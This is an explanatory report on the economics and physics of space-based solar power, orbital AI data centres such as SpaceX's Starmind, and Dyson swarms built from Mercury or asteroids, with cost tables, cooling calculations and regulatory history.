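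The European model also has to meet demand at both noon and midnight, whereas NASA's comparison of costs per kilowatt-hour treats power at those times as equally useful. At the lower cost, a kilowatt of the swarm costs €268 a year and supplies about 8,700 kilowatt-hours, at 3 cents each. A kilowatt of ground solar costs only €28 to €42 a year but might yield 1,100 kilowatt-hours in Europe, so its electricity costs about the same before any storage costs. The swarm can therefore cost nine times as much per kilowatt as ground solar and still become Europe's main source of power. At 14 times the cost, it is only just worth adding to the mix.

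The €268 is based on a 3 percent interest rate, which is low for an untried technology. At 10 percent, the swarm would cost about €430 a year per kilowatt. Ground solar would also cost more at that rate, but its owners can start selling power as soon as the first rows of panels are ready, while NASA expects the swarm to take more than seven years to assemble.

Che and his colleagues told pv magazine, in *UK study finds space-based solar could supply 80% of Europe’s renewable energy*, that they took their specifications entirely from NASA and did not consult European space solar companies. Those companies have lighter designs. According to the consultancy Oliver Wyman's *A Space-Based Energy Addition To Move The World To Net Zero*, a satellite called CASSIOPeiA would deliver up to 2 gigawatts and have a mass of just over 2,000 tons, about a third of the swarm's. It would cost €6 billion to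 €9 billion, or €3,000 to €4,500 per kilowatt. London Economics, another consultancy, expects a first satellite of 1.4 gigawatts to cost €9.8 billion, or €7,000 per kilowatt, after €15.8 billion of research and development. These figures are much closer to NASA's improved case than to its original estimate, but they are untested because nobody has built a satellite of this kind.

### Tests and contracts

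The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) carried out the first test of beaming power from orbit in 2023. A small array of transmitters on its spacecraft lit two LEDs about 30 centimetres away, then sent a beam to the roof of a laboratory in Pasadena, where a receiver detected it. The test showed that the array could steer its beam in space without moving parts, by adjusting the timing of the waves from each transmitter. Far too little power reached the ground to be useful. According to Freethink's *NASA lays out the path to space-based solar power*, Caltech's team concluded that space solar power could work but was not yet economical.

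Government and university projects elsewhere are at an earlier stage. Ling (2026), in *The Chinese scientists hoping to use a space solar plant*, describes a test rig at Xidian University, where a 4.8-metre mirror hangs from a 75-metre tower and the team sends power over 100 metres. The project's chief calls the technical and financial obstacles staggering. Japan's OHISAMA satellite, which should beam about a kilowatt from low orbit, was once due to fly in 2025. In October 2026, Live Science's *'We're not a competitor to fusion. We are fusion'* listed it, the Chinese project and Britain's Space Solar among those aiming for test launches within five years. The European Space Agency has funded design studies and component research through its Solaris programme.

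American startups have gone further commercially, because data centres need a lot of power quickly and will pay more for it. Overview Energy plans to shine infrared lasers from geosynchronous orbit onto existing solar farms, so that they produce electricity at night without new equipment on the ground. The Next Web's *Meta signs a deal to beam solar energy from space* reports that Meta has agreed to take up to 1 gigawatt, starting in 2030. So far Overview has sent power from a Cessna to a receiver 5 kilometres below (Jones, 2025, *Overview Energy exits stealth with airborne power beaming demo*), and it plans a test from low orbit in 2028. The company says the beam is weak enough to look into safely. It would deal with clouds by switching each satellite between solar farms in different places (isstracker.pl, *Overview Energy demonstrates technologies for space solar power*). This would keep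 the satellite in use, but a customer under the clouds would still need another source of power.

Virtus Solis, a Michigan company, prefers microwaves. In September 2026 it agreed to supply 100 megawatts for 20 years to Brae Systems, which is developing data centres on the sea floor. Nexithon Technologies' *Space-Based Solar Just Signed Its First Paying Customer* (2026) gives the amount as 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, which assumes continuous delivery of 100 megawatts with no breakdowns. Virtus Solis plans its first public demonstration of the system for March 2027.

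Virtus Solis's satellites would follow long elliptical orbits that keep each one in view of a receiver for up to ten hours, so continuous supply would require at least three groups of satellites. Foust (2026), in *Can data centers close the case for space-based solar power?*, reports that the company wants to build a million 1-kilowatt modules a year on each assembly line, using television manufacturers' methods. Production at that scale would provide the experience NASA's cost estimates depend on, but only if the company finds customers for gigawatts of power. Neither Virtus Solis nor Meta's supplier can yet produce the electricity it has contracted to provide.

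Remote military bases may be a more realistic first market, since delivering fuel to them is expensive and dangerous. Jewett (2026) reports in *Katalyst to Demo Space-Based Power Beaming for Pentagon Energy Investment Program* that a Pentagon energy programme has chosen the company Katalyst Space to take part in a demonstration of beaming power to remote locations.

Reflect Orbital wants to avoid converting the energy in space by using mirrors to light solar farms after dark. It received permission for its first mirror in July 2026 and could launch tens of thousands over ten years (Wall, 2026, *Reflect Orbital just got permission to launch its 1st space mirror*). The first launch has since slipped to 2027. Because the Sun is a disc in the sky rather than a point, its reflection spreads out, and from 600 kilometres up even a perfect mirror lights a circle more than 5 kilometres across. Lighting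 that circle at 200 watts per square metre, the daily average at a sunny site, would take about 9,000 mirrors, each 20 metres by 20 metres, all overhead at once.

### Ground solar with storage

Dan Kammen, an energy professor at Johns Hopkins University, told the conference Foust attended that he used to think space solar would never beat solar panels and batteries on the ground, because they were improving so fast. Falling launch prices have made him more hopeful, though panels and batteries are still getting cheaper too.

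A desert solar farm needs about 5.5 kilowatts of panels and 17 kilowatt-hours of batteries to supply 1 kilowatt day and night. At $700 per kilowatt for installed panels and $125 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, both reasonable prices for a large project today, this costs about $6,000. NASA's swarm would cost more than seven times as much on the original estimate, and about half as much as the solar farm with every improvement. It would need almost all of those improvements by 2050 to be cheaper than a solar farm is now, and solar farms will have had another 24 years to improve by then.

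The comparison favours satellites more in northern countries. A solar panel in Germany produces around a sixth as much in December as in June, and a battery that stored summer power for winter would earn money only once a year. This seasonal gap is the best argument for beaming power to Europe, though the satellites would still have to compete with wind, nuclear power and electricity imported by cable from sunnier places.

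Solar power satellites would do little for the people who have the least energy now. Most of the roughly 700 million people without electricity live in sub-Saharan Africa, which has plenty of sunlight but few power lines. A 2-gigawatt receiver needs a large grid to distribute its output, while a family can start with a single solar panel and a battery.

Launch capacity would also limit how much power satellites could add worldwide. With electric thrusters, each of NASA's swarms has a mass of about 6,900 tonnes. If rockets carried a million tonnes a year, as Musk hopes Starship will, and the hardware lasted 15 years, they could keep about 2,200 swarms in orbit. Those would deliver 4.4 terawatts, less than a quarter of present world energy supply, and every launch would be needed to replace old satellites. Lighter designs or factories on the Moon could raise that limit, but beamed power would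 still add to Earth's waste heat.

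## Running data centres in orbit

A solar power satellite loses more than half of its electricity on the way to the grid. A data centre in orbit would avoid most of that loss by using the power on board and sending down only the results of its calculations.

Orbital data centres have become a popular idea because AI companies want more electricity than they can easily get. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, concludes that they could compete on cost with data centres on Earth within three to five years if SpaceX's Starship develops as planned. Orbit is unlikely to host a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030.

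### Google's and SpaceX's plans

In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a design for satellites that carry its own AI chips. They would fly in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, which passes near the poles and follows the boundary between day and night, keeping them in sunlight almost all the time. Because chips in a data centre have to exchange data very quickly, Google would keep the satellites no more than about a kilometre apart and connect them with laser links, each carrying 1 to 2 terabits per second. Today's commercial laser links, which span thousands of kilometres, carry at most about a tenth as much.

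Google also fired protons at one of its chips to test its resistance to radiation. According to Forethought, the memory first showed irregularities at 2.7 times the dose a shielded chip would receive in five years at an altitude of 550 kilometres. The chip had no permanent faults even at 20 times the five-year dose.

SpaceX's plan, called Starmind, is far larger. In January 2026 the company applied to launch up to a million satellites, about 90 times as many as it has in orbit now. They would pass data by laser to its Starlink internet satellites, which would relay it to the ground. Each would be 70 to 75 metres in size, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026). The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX as calling the system a first step towards a "Kardashev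 II-level civilization". The Sun emits about four quadrillion times as much power as the 100 gigawatts of computing that SpaceX aims to add each year.

The US Federal Communications Commission approved most of SpaceX's plan for up to a million data-centre satellites on November 25, 2026. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026) lists four deadlines: one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), however, reports that the order does not specify whether SpaceX must launch them all. SpaceX had asked the commission not to set deadlines and to allow orbits up to 2,000 kilometres, but the commission allowed them only up to 1,002. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital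 Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX may use radio only for backup and emergency control of the satellites and must stop transmitting if it interferes with other operators.

The licence is weak evidence that SpaceX will build the system. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, points out that the company did not have to post the bond that satellite operators can forfeit if they fail to launch. The commission also declined to judge whether orbital data centres make commercial sense. It rejected petitions from Amazon's satellite internet business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. Opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn the decision, according to Pultarova (2026), in *Pollution and collision risks*.

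Computing in orbit already works on a small scale. The startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with an Nvidia AI chip in 2025, and a group of 12 Chinese satellites has run one of Alibaba's language models. It is not yet known whether orbital computing can be made cheap enough to replace data centres on the ground.

### The cost of power in orbit

Forethought estimates that a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces three to five times as much electricity as the same panel at a good site on the ground. The gap is smaller than the nearly sevenfold difference in average sunlight, partly because large solar farms turn their panels to follow the Sun. Panels in orbit also need no batteries for the night, but launching them costs money.

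With panels like those on Starlink satellites, a kilowatt of continuous power in orbit costs

C = 1,198 + 17.56 L,

where C is in dollars and L is the launch price in dollars per kilogram. The first term is the cost of the hardware and the second is the cost of launching its 17.56 kilograms. That mass includes about 50 percent more panels than the satellite needs at first, because cheap silicon cells lose roughly 8 percent of their output a year in orbit.

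Forethought estimates that a continuous kilowatt on the ground, from solar panels with 12 hours of batteries and a backup gas turbine, would cost $5,590. Power in orbit would cost the same if the launch price were about $250 a kilogram. At today's launch price, which Forethought puts at $1,500 a kilogram, power in orbit would cost about $27,500 per kilowatt, nearly five times as much. Without the gas turbine, the ground system would need 80 hours of batteries and cost $20,300, so orbit would break even at a launch price of about $1,100 a kilogram.

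The $250 threshold is too favourable to orbit because it compares only the cost of building each system, and the satellites last five years while a solar farm can last 20 or more. If the owner spreads the ground system's cost over 20 years with interest at 7 percent, orbit breaks even at about $55 a kilogram, or a little over $70 if the batteries need replacing after ten years. For power alone, the better guide is Forethought's other threshold of $50, below which power from orbit would be cheaper than any present source on the ground.

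### The cost of a whole data centre

Forethought's comparison of complete data centres avoids this problem by spreading the cost of the ground buildings and power plant over 20 years and assuming the satellites are replaced every five. The table gives the cost of one gigawatt for five years. The last column excludes chips and other computing hardware, which cost $25.6 billion in every case.

| Data centre | Total cost | Cost without computing hardware |
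|---|---|---|
| Ground, grid power | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, solar and batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 a kilogram | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, $100 a kilogram, servers 17% lighter | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, $50 a kilogram, servers 54% lighter | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

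Data centres in orbit become competitive at a launch price of around $100 a kilogram, when they are 5 percent cheaper than the cheapest ground option. At $50 they are 18 percent cheaper. The savings are limited because the computing hardware costs the same in both places. Even if everything else in orbit were free, a company would save only about 30 percent.

Canales reviewed four other cost models, which put computing in orbit at about one and a half to more than three times the cost on the ground. He discloses that he used to work at Viasat, but Forethought's figures also imply that orbit is more expensive at today's launch price. In one of its scenarios, 1,095 Starship launches carry 4 gigawatts of computing, or about 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt at 150 tonnes a launch. At $1,500 a kilogram, launching that much would cost $62 billion per gigawatt. Launch and chips together would cost more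 than twice as much as a data centre on the ground, even excluding the cost of the satellites. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably about how far launch costs will fall.

### What Starship would have to achieve

Forethought estimated Starship's launch cost from how many times SpaceX can reuse each of the rocket's two stages. The booster lifts the rocket through the lower atmosphere, and the upper stage carries the cargo to orbit. Forethought assumed the booster costs $60 million to build and the upper stage $30 million.

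| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 tonnes | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 tonnes | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 tonnes | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tonnes | $51 |
| 50 | 50 | $4.8 million | 150 tonnes | $32 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 tonnes | $19 |

A reusable rocket carries less payload because it has to keep some fuel for landing. Reusing only Starship's booster would leave orbital data centres costing much more than those on the ground, so SpaceX has to reuse the upper stage too. Ten flights of each stage would be enough to break even. SpaceX's Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times, and one has flown 33 times, but the company throws away their upper stages. Fuel and ground operations set a minimum launch cost of about $13 a kilogram, however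 often Starship flies.

Starship had flown 11 times when Forethought made these estimates. Since then it has reached orbit twice, and SpaceX has caught its first upper stage. The next step is to fly a caught upper stage again without lengthy repairs. The stage's underside reaches more than 1,400 °C during re-entry, and Elon Musk has called a reusable heat shield the biggest remaining problem.

The table shows SpaceX's own costs, and SpaceX can charge other companies more. Rivals such as Starcloud would have to pay what SpaceX charges until another company has a comparable rocket, which Forethought thinks is three to five years away. SpaceX owns the AI company xAI, so it could find orbital data centres profitable well before its customers do.

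The number of launches may be a harder limit than their cost. US regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites, enough for roughly half a gigawatt of computing. In its share prospectus, SpaceX says its goal of 100 gigawatts a year will require "thousands of launches per year". At 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, that goal would take about 27,000 launches a year, or 75 a day. If the satellites had a mass of only 10 kilograms per kilowatt, 5,000 launches of 200 tonnes each would be enough. But the lightest solar array and radiator that Forethought considers together have a mass of 11 kilograms per kilowatt, without any computers.

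The satellites would also need constant replacement. If each lasts five years, keeping a million in orbit means launching 200,000 a year, 80 times as many as the roughly 2,500 Starlinks SpaceX launched in 2025.

In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX puts 4 gigawatts of data centres in orbit during 2031, after companies have built perhaps 100 gigawatts on the ground. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. The slow scenario is easier to believe, but even it would require more than seven times as many launches a year as regulators now allow, and the fast one would require about 70 times as many.

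Energy is not a serious obstacle here either. Launching a gigawatt of computing would take as much energy as its panels produce in about five months of their five-year life.

### Cooling a gigawatt

On Earth, air or water carries away the heat from computers, but in a vacuum the only way to get rid of it is to radiate it. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates per square metre as

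P = εσT⁴,

where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and ε measures how well the surface radiates, from 0 to 1. White radiator paint has an ε of about 0.92.

At 60 °C (333 kelvin), σT⁴ is 698 watts per square metre. Multiplying by the emissivity, 0.92, gives 643 watts from one side of a flat panel and 1,285 from both. The panel also absorbs sunlight and heat from Earth, which Forethought estimates at 137 watts in total. That leaves about 1,150 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt needs 0.87 square kilometres of radiator. The estimate of absorbed heat is slightly low, because white paint reflects sunlight well but absorbs most of the infrared from Earth. Correcting for this raises the area to 0.91 square kilometres, a square about 950 metres on each side.

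The solar array would have about nine times the area of the radiator. Starlink-type panels supply around 200 watts per square metre when new, so a gigawatt takes roughly 8 square kilometres of them, including spares. A company could divide the system among 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts, each with a radiator measuring 9.5 by 9.5 metres.

The heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the area needed depends strongly on how hot it runs. At 20 °C the radiator would need about 1.6 square kilometres. It cannot run much hotter than 60 °C, because chips automatically slow down at about 83 °C and their liquid coolant must be 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chips.

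The radiator's mass is less certain than its area. The radiators on the International Space Station reject 13 watts per kilogram, so a gigawatt would need 77,000 tonnes of them. Forethought expects carbon-fibre panels to reject 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the mass to between 2,800 and 5,700 tonnes, and to make up only 2 to 5 percent of the total cost. Nobody has flown panels that light. Launching radiators of the space station's design would cost $7.7 billion at $100 a kilogram, which is more than twice the penalty Forethought gives for that case and enough to make orbit uncompetitive. But NASA has tested carbon panels on the ground that imply about 90 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the launch cost to $1.1 billion, so cooling looks like a manageable expense.

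### Chips that nobody can replace

Technicians replace chips that fail on the ground, but a chip that fails in orbit stays broken, and the solar panels and radiator that served it go to waste. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of chips fail each year, based on a cluster of 16,384 chips at Meta. At that rate, a data centre loses 38 percent of its computing power in five years (1 − 0.91⁵).

Ground operators also have to buy replacement chips, so Forethought counts only the wasted equipment and adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. At $100 a kilogram, this comes to about $2.6 billion per gigawatt. The result depends heavily on the failure rate. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days, which would be 17 percent of the chips a year if each failure had permanently disabled one chip. At that rate, an orbital data centre would lose 61 percent of its computing power in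 five years, and its cost advantage at $100 a kilogram would almost disappear. A restart or a new cable can fix some faults, so 17 percent is probably too high for chips on the ground, but nobody knows the rate in orbit.

Radiation could be a bigger problem at higher altitudes. A shielded chip receives about ten times as much radiation at 800 kilometres as at 550, and within one or two years it could reach the dose at which the memory Google tested began to malfunction. Canales reports that nearly all of SpaceX's satellites would fly above 600 kilometres. Thicker shielding would help and is fairly cheap. Forethought estimates that launching a 20-millimetre shell would cost $200,000 at $500 a kilogram, while the chips inside would cost $9 million.

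Orbit also suits some kinds of computing better than others. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to combine their results at every step, and even Google's proposed links between satellites may be too slow for that. Answering users' questions with a finished model is easier because each request can be handled separately. Starcloud would avoid relying on links between satellites by docking 40-megawatt modules to a central structure, but no one has tried assembly in space on that scale.

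Thieves would find it much harder to reach hardware in orbit and steal a model, but an enemy could destroy the hardware more easily. A country with few satellites of its own might release debris into a crowded orbit and disable many data centres at once.

### Debris, pollution and the night sky

Forethought regards debris as a modest threat, because Starlink satellites have had no confirmed failures from debris strikes in about 27,000 satellite-years. But that record is statistically consistent with a rate as high as one failure per 9,000 satellites a year, or about 110 a year in the full Starmind constellation of a million satellites, which would also be bigger targets. Each collision can create fragments that cause more collisions. Starlink satellites already make more than 300,000 manoeuvres a year to avoid other objects, and the number of close approaches grows roughly with the square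 of the number of satellites unless operators arrange their orbits carefully.

Dead satellites remain a danger for longer in higher orbits. Below about 600 kilometres, the upper atmosphere drags them down within years, while at 1,000 kilometres they can stay up for centuries. The commission accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometres. It postponed a decision on whether the company may leave dead satellites in high orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun.

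Burning up old satellites in the atmosphere prevents debris but causes pollution. If orbital data centres drew 100 gigawatts and each satellite lasted five years, about 800,000 tonnes of hardware would have to come down each year. Forethought estimates that this would deposit 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide as the large constellations that companies now plan, and researchers suspect that the particles could damage the ozone layer. Soot from thousands of launches might also be a problem. Moving dead satellites to a higher orbit would avoid the re-entry pollution, but it would take more propellant and leave a growing amount of junk in space.

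Astronomers object to the effect on the night sky. A satellite in constant sunlight can reflect light to the ground after dusk and before dawn, when the sky is dark enough for people to see the satellite. In CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* (2026), one expert warned that the data centres would be "visible from everybody's backyard".

The commission approved the constellation without an environmental review, one of the critics' main complaints according to Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026). SpaceX had dismissed such concerns as "baseless fearmongering", as quoted in the Center for Space Environmentalism's reply (2026). The critics have the better case because, although a pilot fleet would probably do little harm, nobody has studied re-entry on this scale well enough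 to approve a million satellites with confidence.

### Which shortages orbit would relieve

Orbital data centres would help most by avoiding delays over permits and grid connections. In many parts of the United States, a new data centre can wait up to five years for a grid connection, and by mid-2025 local opposition had blocked or delayed about $98 billion of projects. A satellite operator deals mainly with two federal agencies and can then launch the same design repeatedly. But companies on the ground can also get around the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 122 days, partly by installing gas turbines on site.

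The benefit to Earth's energy supply would be small, since a hundred gigawatts is about half a percent of present world energy use. Unlike power beamed down from a satellite, computing in orbit adds almost no waste heat to Earth. It would also cause far less carbon pollution than a data centre running on gas, though Forethought finds that one on the ground running entirely on renewable power would be cleaner still. These benefits depend on companies building in orbit instead of on the ground, but they may well do both.

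Land use is a weaker reason to move data centres into orbit. Solar-powered data centres using 100 gigawatts would take up 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres, less than 0.01 percent of the world's land. Data centres also use relatively little water.

Moving data centres to orbit would not ease a shortage of chips, which account for more than half the cost in every case Forethought considers. Forethought expects that by the time Starship is cheap enough for orbital data centres, chip production will limit their growth more than launches do. Factories on Earth would still have to make every chip, and the metals in the chips would burn up with the satellite, whereas recyclers on the ground could recover some of them.

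## Building a Dyson swarm around the Sun

SpaceX calls its orbital data centres a first step towards a civilisation that uses the power of a whole star. The usual design for doing this is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that surround a star and together capture much of its light. A complete swarm around the Sun would collect 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times as much power as people use now.

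### Dyson's proposal

In 1960 astronomers had just begun listening for radio signals from aliens, which would work only if aliens were transmitting. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, a one-page paper published that year, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for waste heat instead, because no civilisation can avoid giving it off.

If a civilisation grows by 1 percent a year, its population and industry increase a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. By then, Dyson argued, it would need all the light of its star and have enough material to capture it. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere twice as far from the Sun as Earth is, would make a layer 2 to 3 metres thick. Taking Jupiter apart would use about 10³⁷ joules, or 800 years of the Sun's output. The finished sphere would be at 200 to 300 kelvin and glow in the infrared, where telescopes could look for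 it. Dyson did not take the idea very seriously, and called it "a little joke" in a 2008 interview, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

Dyson wrote of a "spherical shell", and science fiction writers took him to mean a solid one. *Dyson Sphere FAQ* explains that he proposed a great many independently orbiting structures. A solid shell would collapse under the Sun's gravity. The stress in it is GMρ/2r, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, ρ the density of the material and r the radius. A reader's note on Dyson's paper puts this at about 2.4 × 10¹² newtons per square metre at Earth's distance, more than 20 times what perfect chemical bonds could bear. A thicker shell would not help, because the stress does not depend on thickness.

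Even an unbreakable shell would not stay in place. A uniform shell and the Sun exert no net gravitational force on each other wherever the Sun is inside the shell, so after a small push the shell would drift until it hit the Sun. Separate collectors avoid both problems because each follows its own orbit.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how people might build a swarm to power the launch of probes to other galaxies. They propose taking the material from Mercury, which is about 70 percent metal and already close to the Sun. A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over that sphere, would provide 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They expect the collectors to be mirrors much thinner than this, mounted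 on stiff struts and focusing light onto heat engines or solar cells.

The work begins with automated machines and one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Electric launchers throw rock into space, and factories turn half of it into collectors. The collectors beam their power back to Mercury to launch more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight a collector catches arrives as useful power, a tenth of this power goes into lifting rock, and the rock takes five years to become a working collector.

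Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules at first, and less as the planet shrinks. The total energy needed to pull the planet apart against its own gravity, called its binding energy, is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in 79 minutes. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

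The timetable is so short because a collector takes less than three days to generate the energy used to make it. Each square metre requires 7.84 kilograms of rock, half of which is discarded. Lifting and processing the rock takes about 700 megajoules, and a square metre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun delivers about 3,000 watts. The main limit on speed is therefore the five-year wait for new collectors. A simple equation using the same assumptions gives about 35 years for the whole planet, close to the published answer. With a one-year wait, it gives about 10 years.

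### The heat problem

By the end of this schedule, around 10²⁴ watts would be flowing to Mercury. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman points out that much of this power would turn into heat, which the planet could lose only by radiating it away. If all of it became heat, the surface would have to reach about 22,000 kelvin. Mercury's iron and rock melt at around 2,000 kelvin and boil at around 3,000, and even tantalum hafnium carbide, which has one of the highest melting points known, melts at around 4,000.

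At 1,000 kelvin, which is already too hot for ordinary electronics, Mercury's surface radiates about 4 × 10¹⁸ watts. If a tenth of the power used there became heat, the other nine tenths, about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ watts, could lift rock, and dismantling the planet would take about 1,500 years. The table gives the time for other temperatures and shares of waste heat.

| Surface temperature | Heat radiated | Years if 10% becomes heat | Years if 50% does | Years if 90% does |
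|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ W | 1,500 | 13,000 | 121,000 |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ W | 93 | 840 | 7,600 |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10²⁰ W | 18 | 170 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10²¹ W | 6 | 53 | 470 |

The last column matches Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption that only a tenth of the power lifts rock, if the rest is all used on Mercury. Every time in the table would actually be about two thirds longer, because the planet has less surface from which to radiate heat as it shrinks.

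Storing the heat inside Mercury would not help much, because heat would travel only about 25 metres through rock in ten years. A better option is to let the launched rock carry the heat away and cool in space. If the launchers were 95 percent efficient, their waste heat would warm the rock by about 950 degrees at the start and by an average of 570 over the whole job. Factories could also refine the rock in orbit, where there is room for large radiators. These measures could shorten the work a great deal, but only if the launchers could transfer that much heat to the rock without overheating.

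Digging would also be difficult. Removing most of the planet in four years would lower the ground by more than a kilometre a day on average, and the launchers would have to move down with it.

### The argument about concentrating power

Critics have also objected that nobody could deliver so much power to Mercury. No arrangement of mirrors or lenses can make a target hotter than the source of the light, so mirrors could not make Mercury's surface hotter than the Sun's. That limits the power they could deliver to about 5 × 10²¹ watts, roughly 1/200 of what the plan needs at its peak.

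Sandberg has replied that the plan uses generators in orbit, not mirrors, to send the power to Mercury. Mirrors may focus sunlight onto the generators, which turn it into electricity and beam the power to receivers on the planet, perhaps as microwaves. The critics answered that this makes no difference, because concentrating the Sun's heat by any method would break the second law of thermodynamics and allow a perpetual motion machine.

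A laser running on solar panels can make a small spot hotter than the surface of the Sun without breaking the second law of thermodynamics. The law forbids moving heat from a cold object to a hotter one without doing work. A solar generator turns part of the sunlight into work and releases the rest as heat into cold space, and the work can then heat a target to any temperature.

The critics are right about cooling. Radiating 10²⁴ watts at 1,000 kelvin would take radiators with 240,000 times Mercury's surface area. Sandberg accepts that waste heat might slow mining concentrated in one place. He now prefers to build much lighter collectors from asteroids, which would also spread the heat over many sites. He considers it harder to work out how many of each kind of machine to build at each stage.

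### Lighter collectors

Sandberg now imagines the collectors as statites, sheets of foil so light that the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity and lets them hover instead of orbiting. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, gives the required mass for a perfect reflector as 1.53 grams per square metre. An aluminium film 15 nanometres thick is still reflective and has a mass of only 0.04 grams per square metre, so most of a statite's mass could go into supports and equipment.

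The table shows how much of Mercury a complete sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun would use for each of three kinds of collector. The times assume that the surface is at 1,000 kelvin, a tenth of the power becomes heat, and half the rock is wasted.

| Collector | Mass per square metre | Share of Mercury used | Shortest time allowed by heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg's | 3.92 kg | all of it | 1,500 years |
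| Plastic film like Binder's solar panels | 100 g | 2.6% | 63 years |
| Statite foil | 1.5 g | 0.04% | 1 year |

Heat therefore rules out dismantling Mercury in 31 years by the published method, but it does not rule out building a swarm within decades. The foil for a complete sphere would have a mass of about 6.4 × 10¹⁶ tonnes, less than 3 percent of the asteroid belt, so the belt could supply the material instead of Mercury. However, sunlight in the belt is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, so the initial stock of machines would grow more slowly. The mass estimate leaves out the generators that would receive the light from the foil, and these could easily have more mass than the foil itself.

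### Estimating what nobody can build yet

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering. They look for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build, without predicting that anyone will build them. To keep the designs plausible, they assume that people will eventually be able to copy any natural process and automate any task they can do themselves.

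*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, proposes a way to estimate how soon advanced AI could build a particular technology. It involves stating how many AI workers there are and what they can do, then estimating the time and resources they would need. The paper says almost nobody does this. Ajeya Cotra, for example, argues that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably take only a year or two to develop technologies such as spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but sees little work on how long any particular technology would then take. The only public example it could find was Damon Binder's study of how fast solar power could grow with robot labour.

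Epoch AI defends exploratory engineering with two successful examples. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay signals around the world, about 19 years before anyone did it. Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they worked. Both were also mainly about what physics allows, whereas G. Harry Stine's forecast that launches would be cheap by 1990 depended on costs and dates, and it was badly wrong.

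Such estimates are useful even when they are wrong. Armstrong and Sandberg stated the assumptions behind their Mercury plan, so a blogger could find the missing one and calculate how much it mattered. AI labour could shorten the five-year wait for new collectors by speeding up the factories, and could design lighter collectors. But adding workers would not increase the heat radiated by a surface at 1,000 kelvin. Someone who expects a swarm within a few years of advanced AI therefore has to assume very light collectors or a way to cool the mines, as well as a great deal of labour.

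### How much work a swarm could do

A swarm eventually has to radiate as waste heat whatever energy it does not beam elsewhere, but the energy can do useful work on the way. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres*, calculated the most that physics allows and found that it comes down to a form of the Carnot limit, the highest possible efficiency of a heat engine:

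maximum efficiency = 1 − T/T☉,

where T is the temperature at which the swarm radiates and T☉ is the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,770 kelvin.

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance that used all its power locally would be at about 630 kelvin, so up to 89 percent of the sunlight could do work. A swarm at 300 kelvin, a comfortable temperature for people, would raise that limit only to 95 percent. It would have to be 1.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is and have 20 times the area of the one at Mercury's distance.

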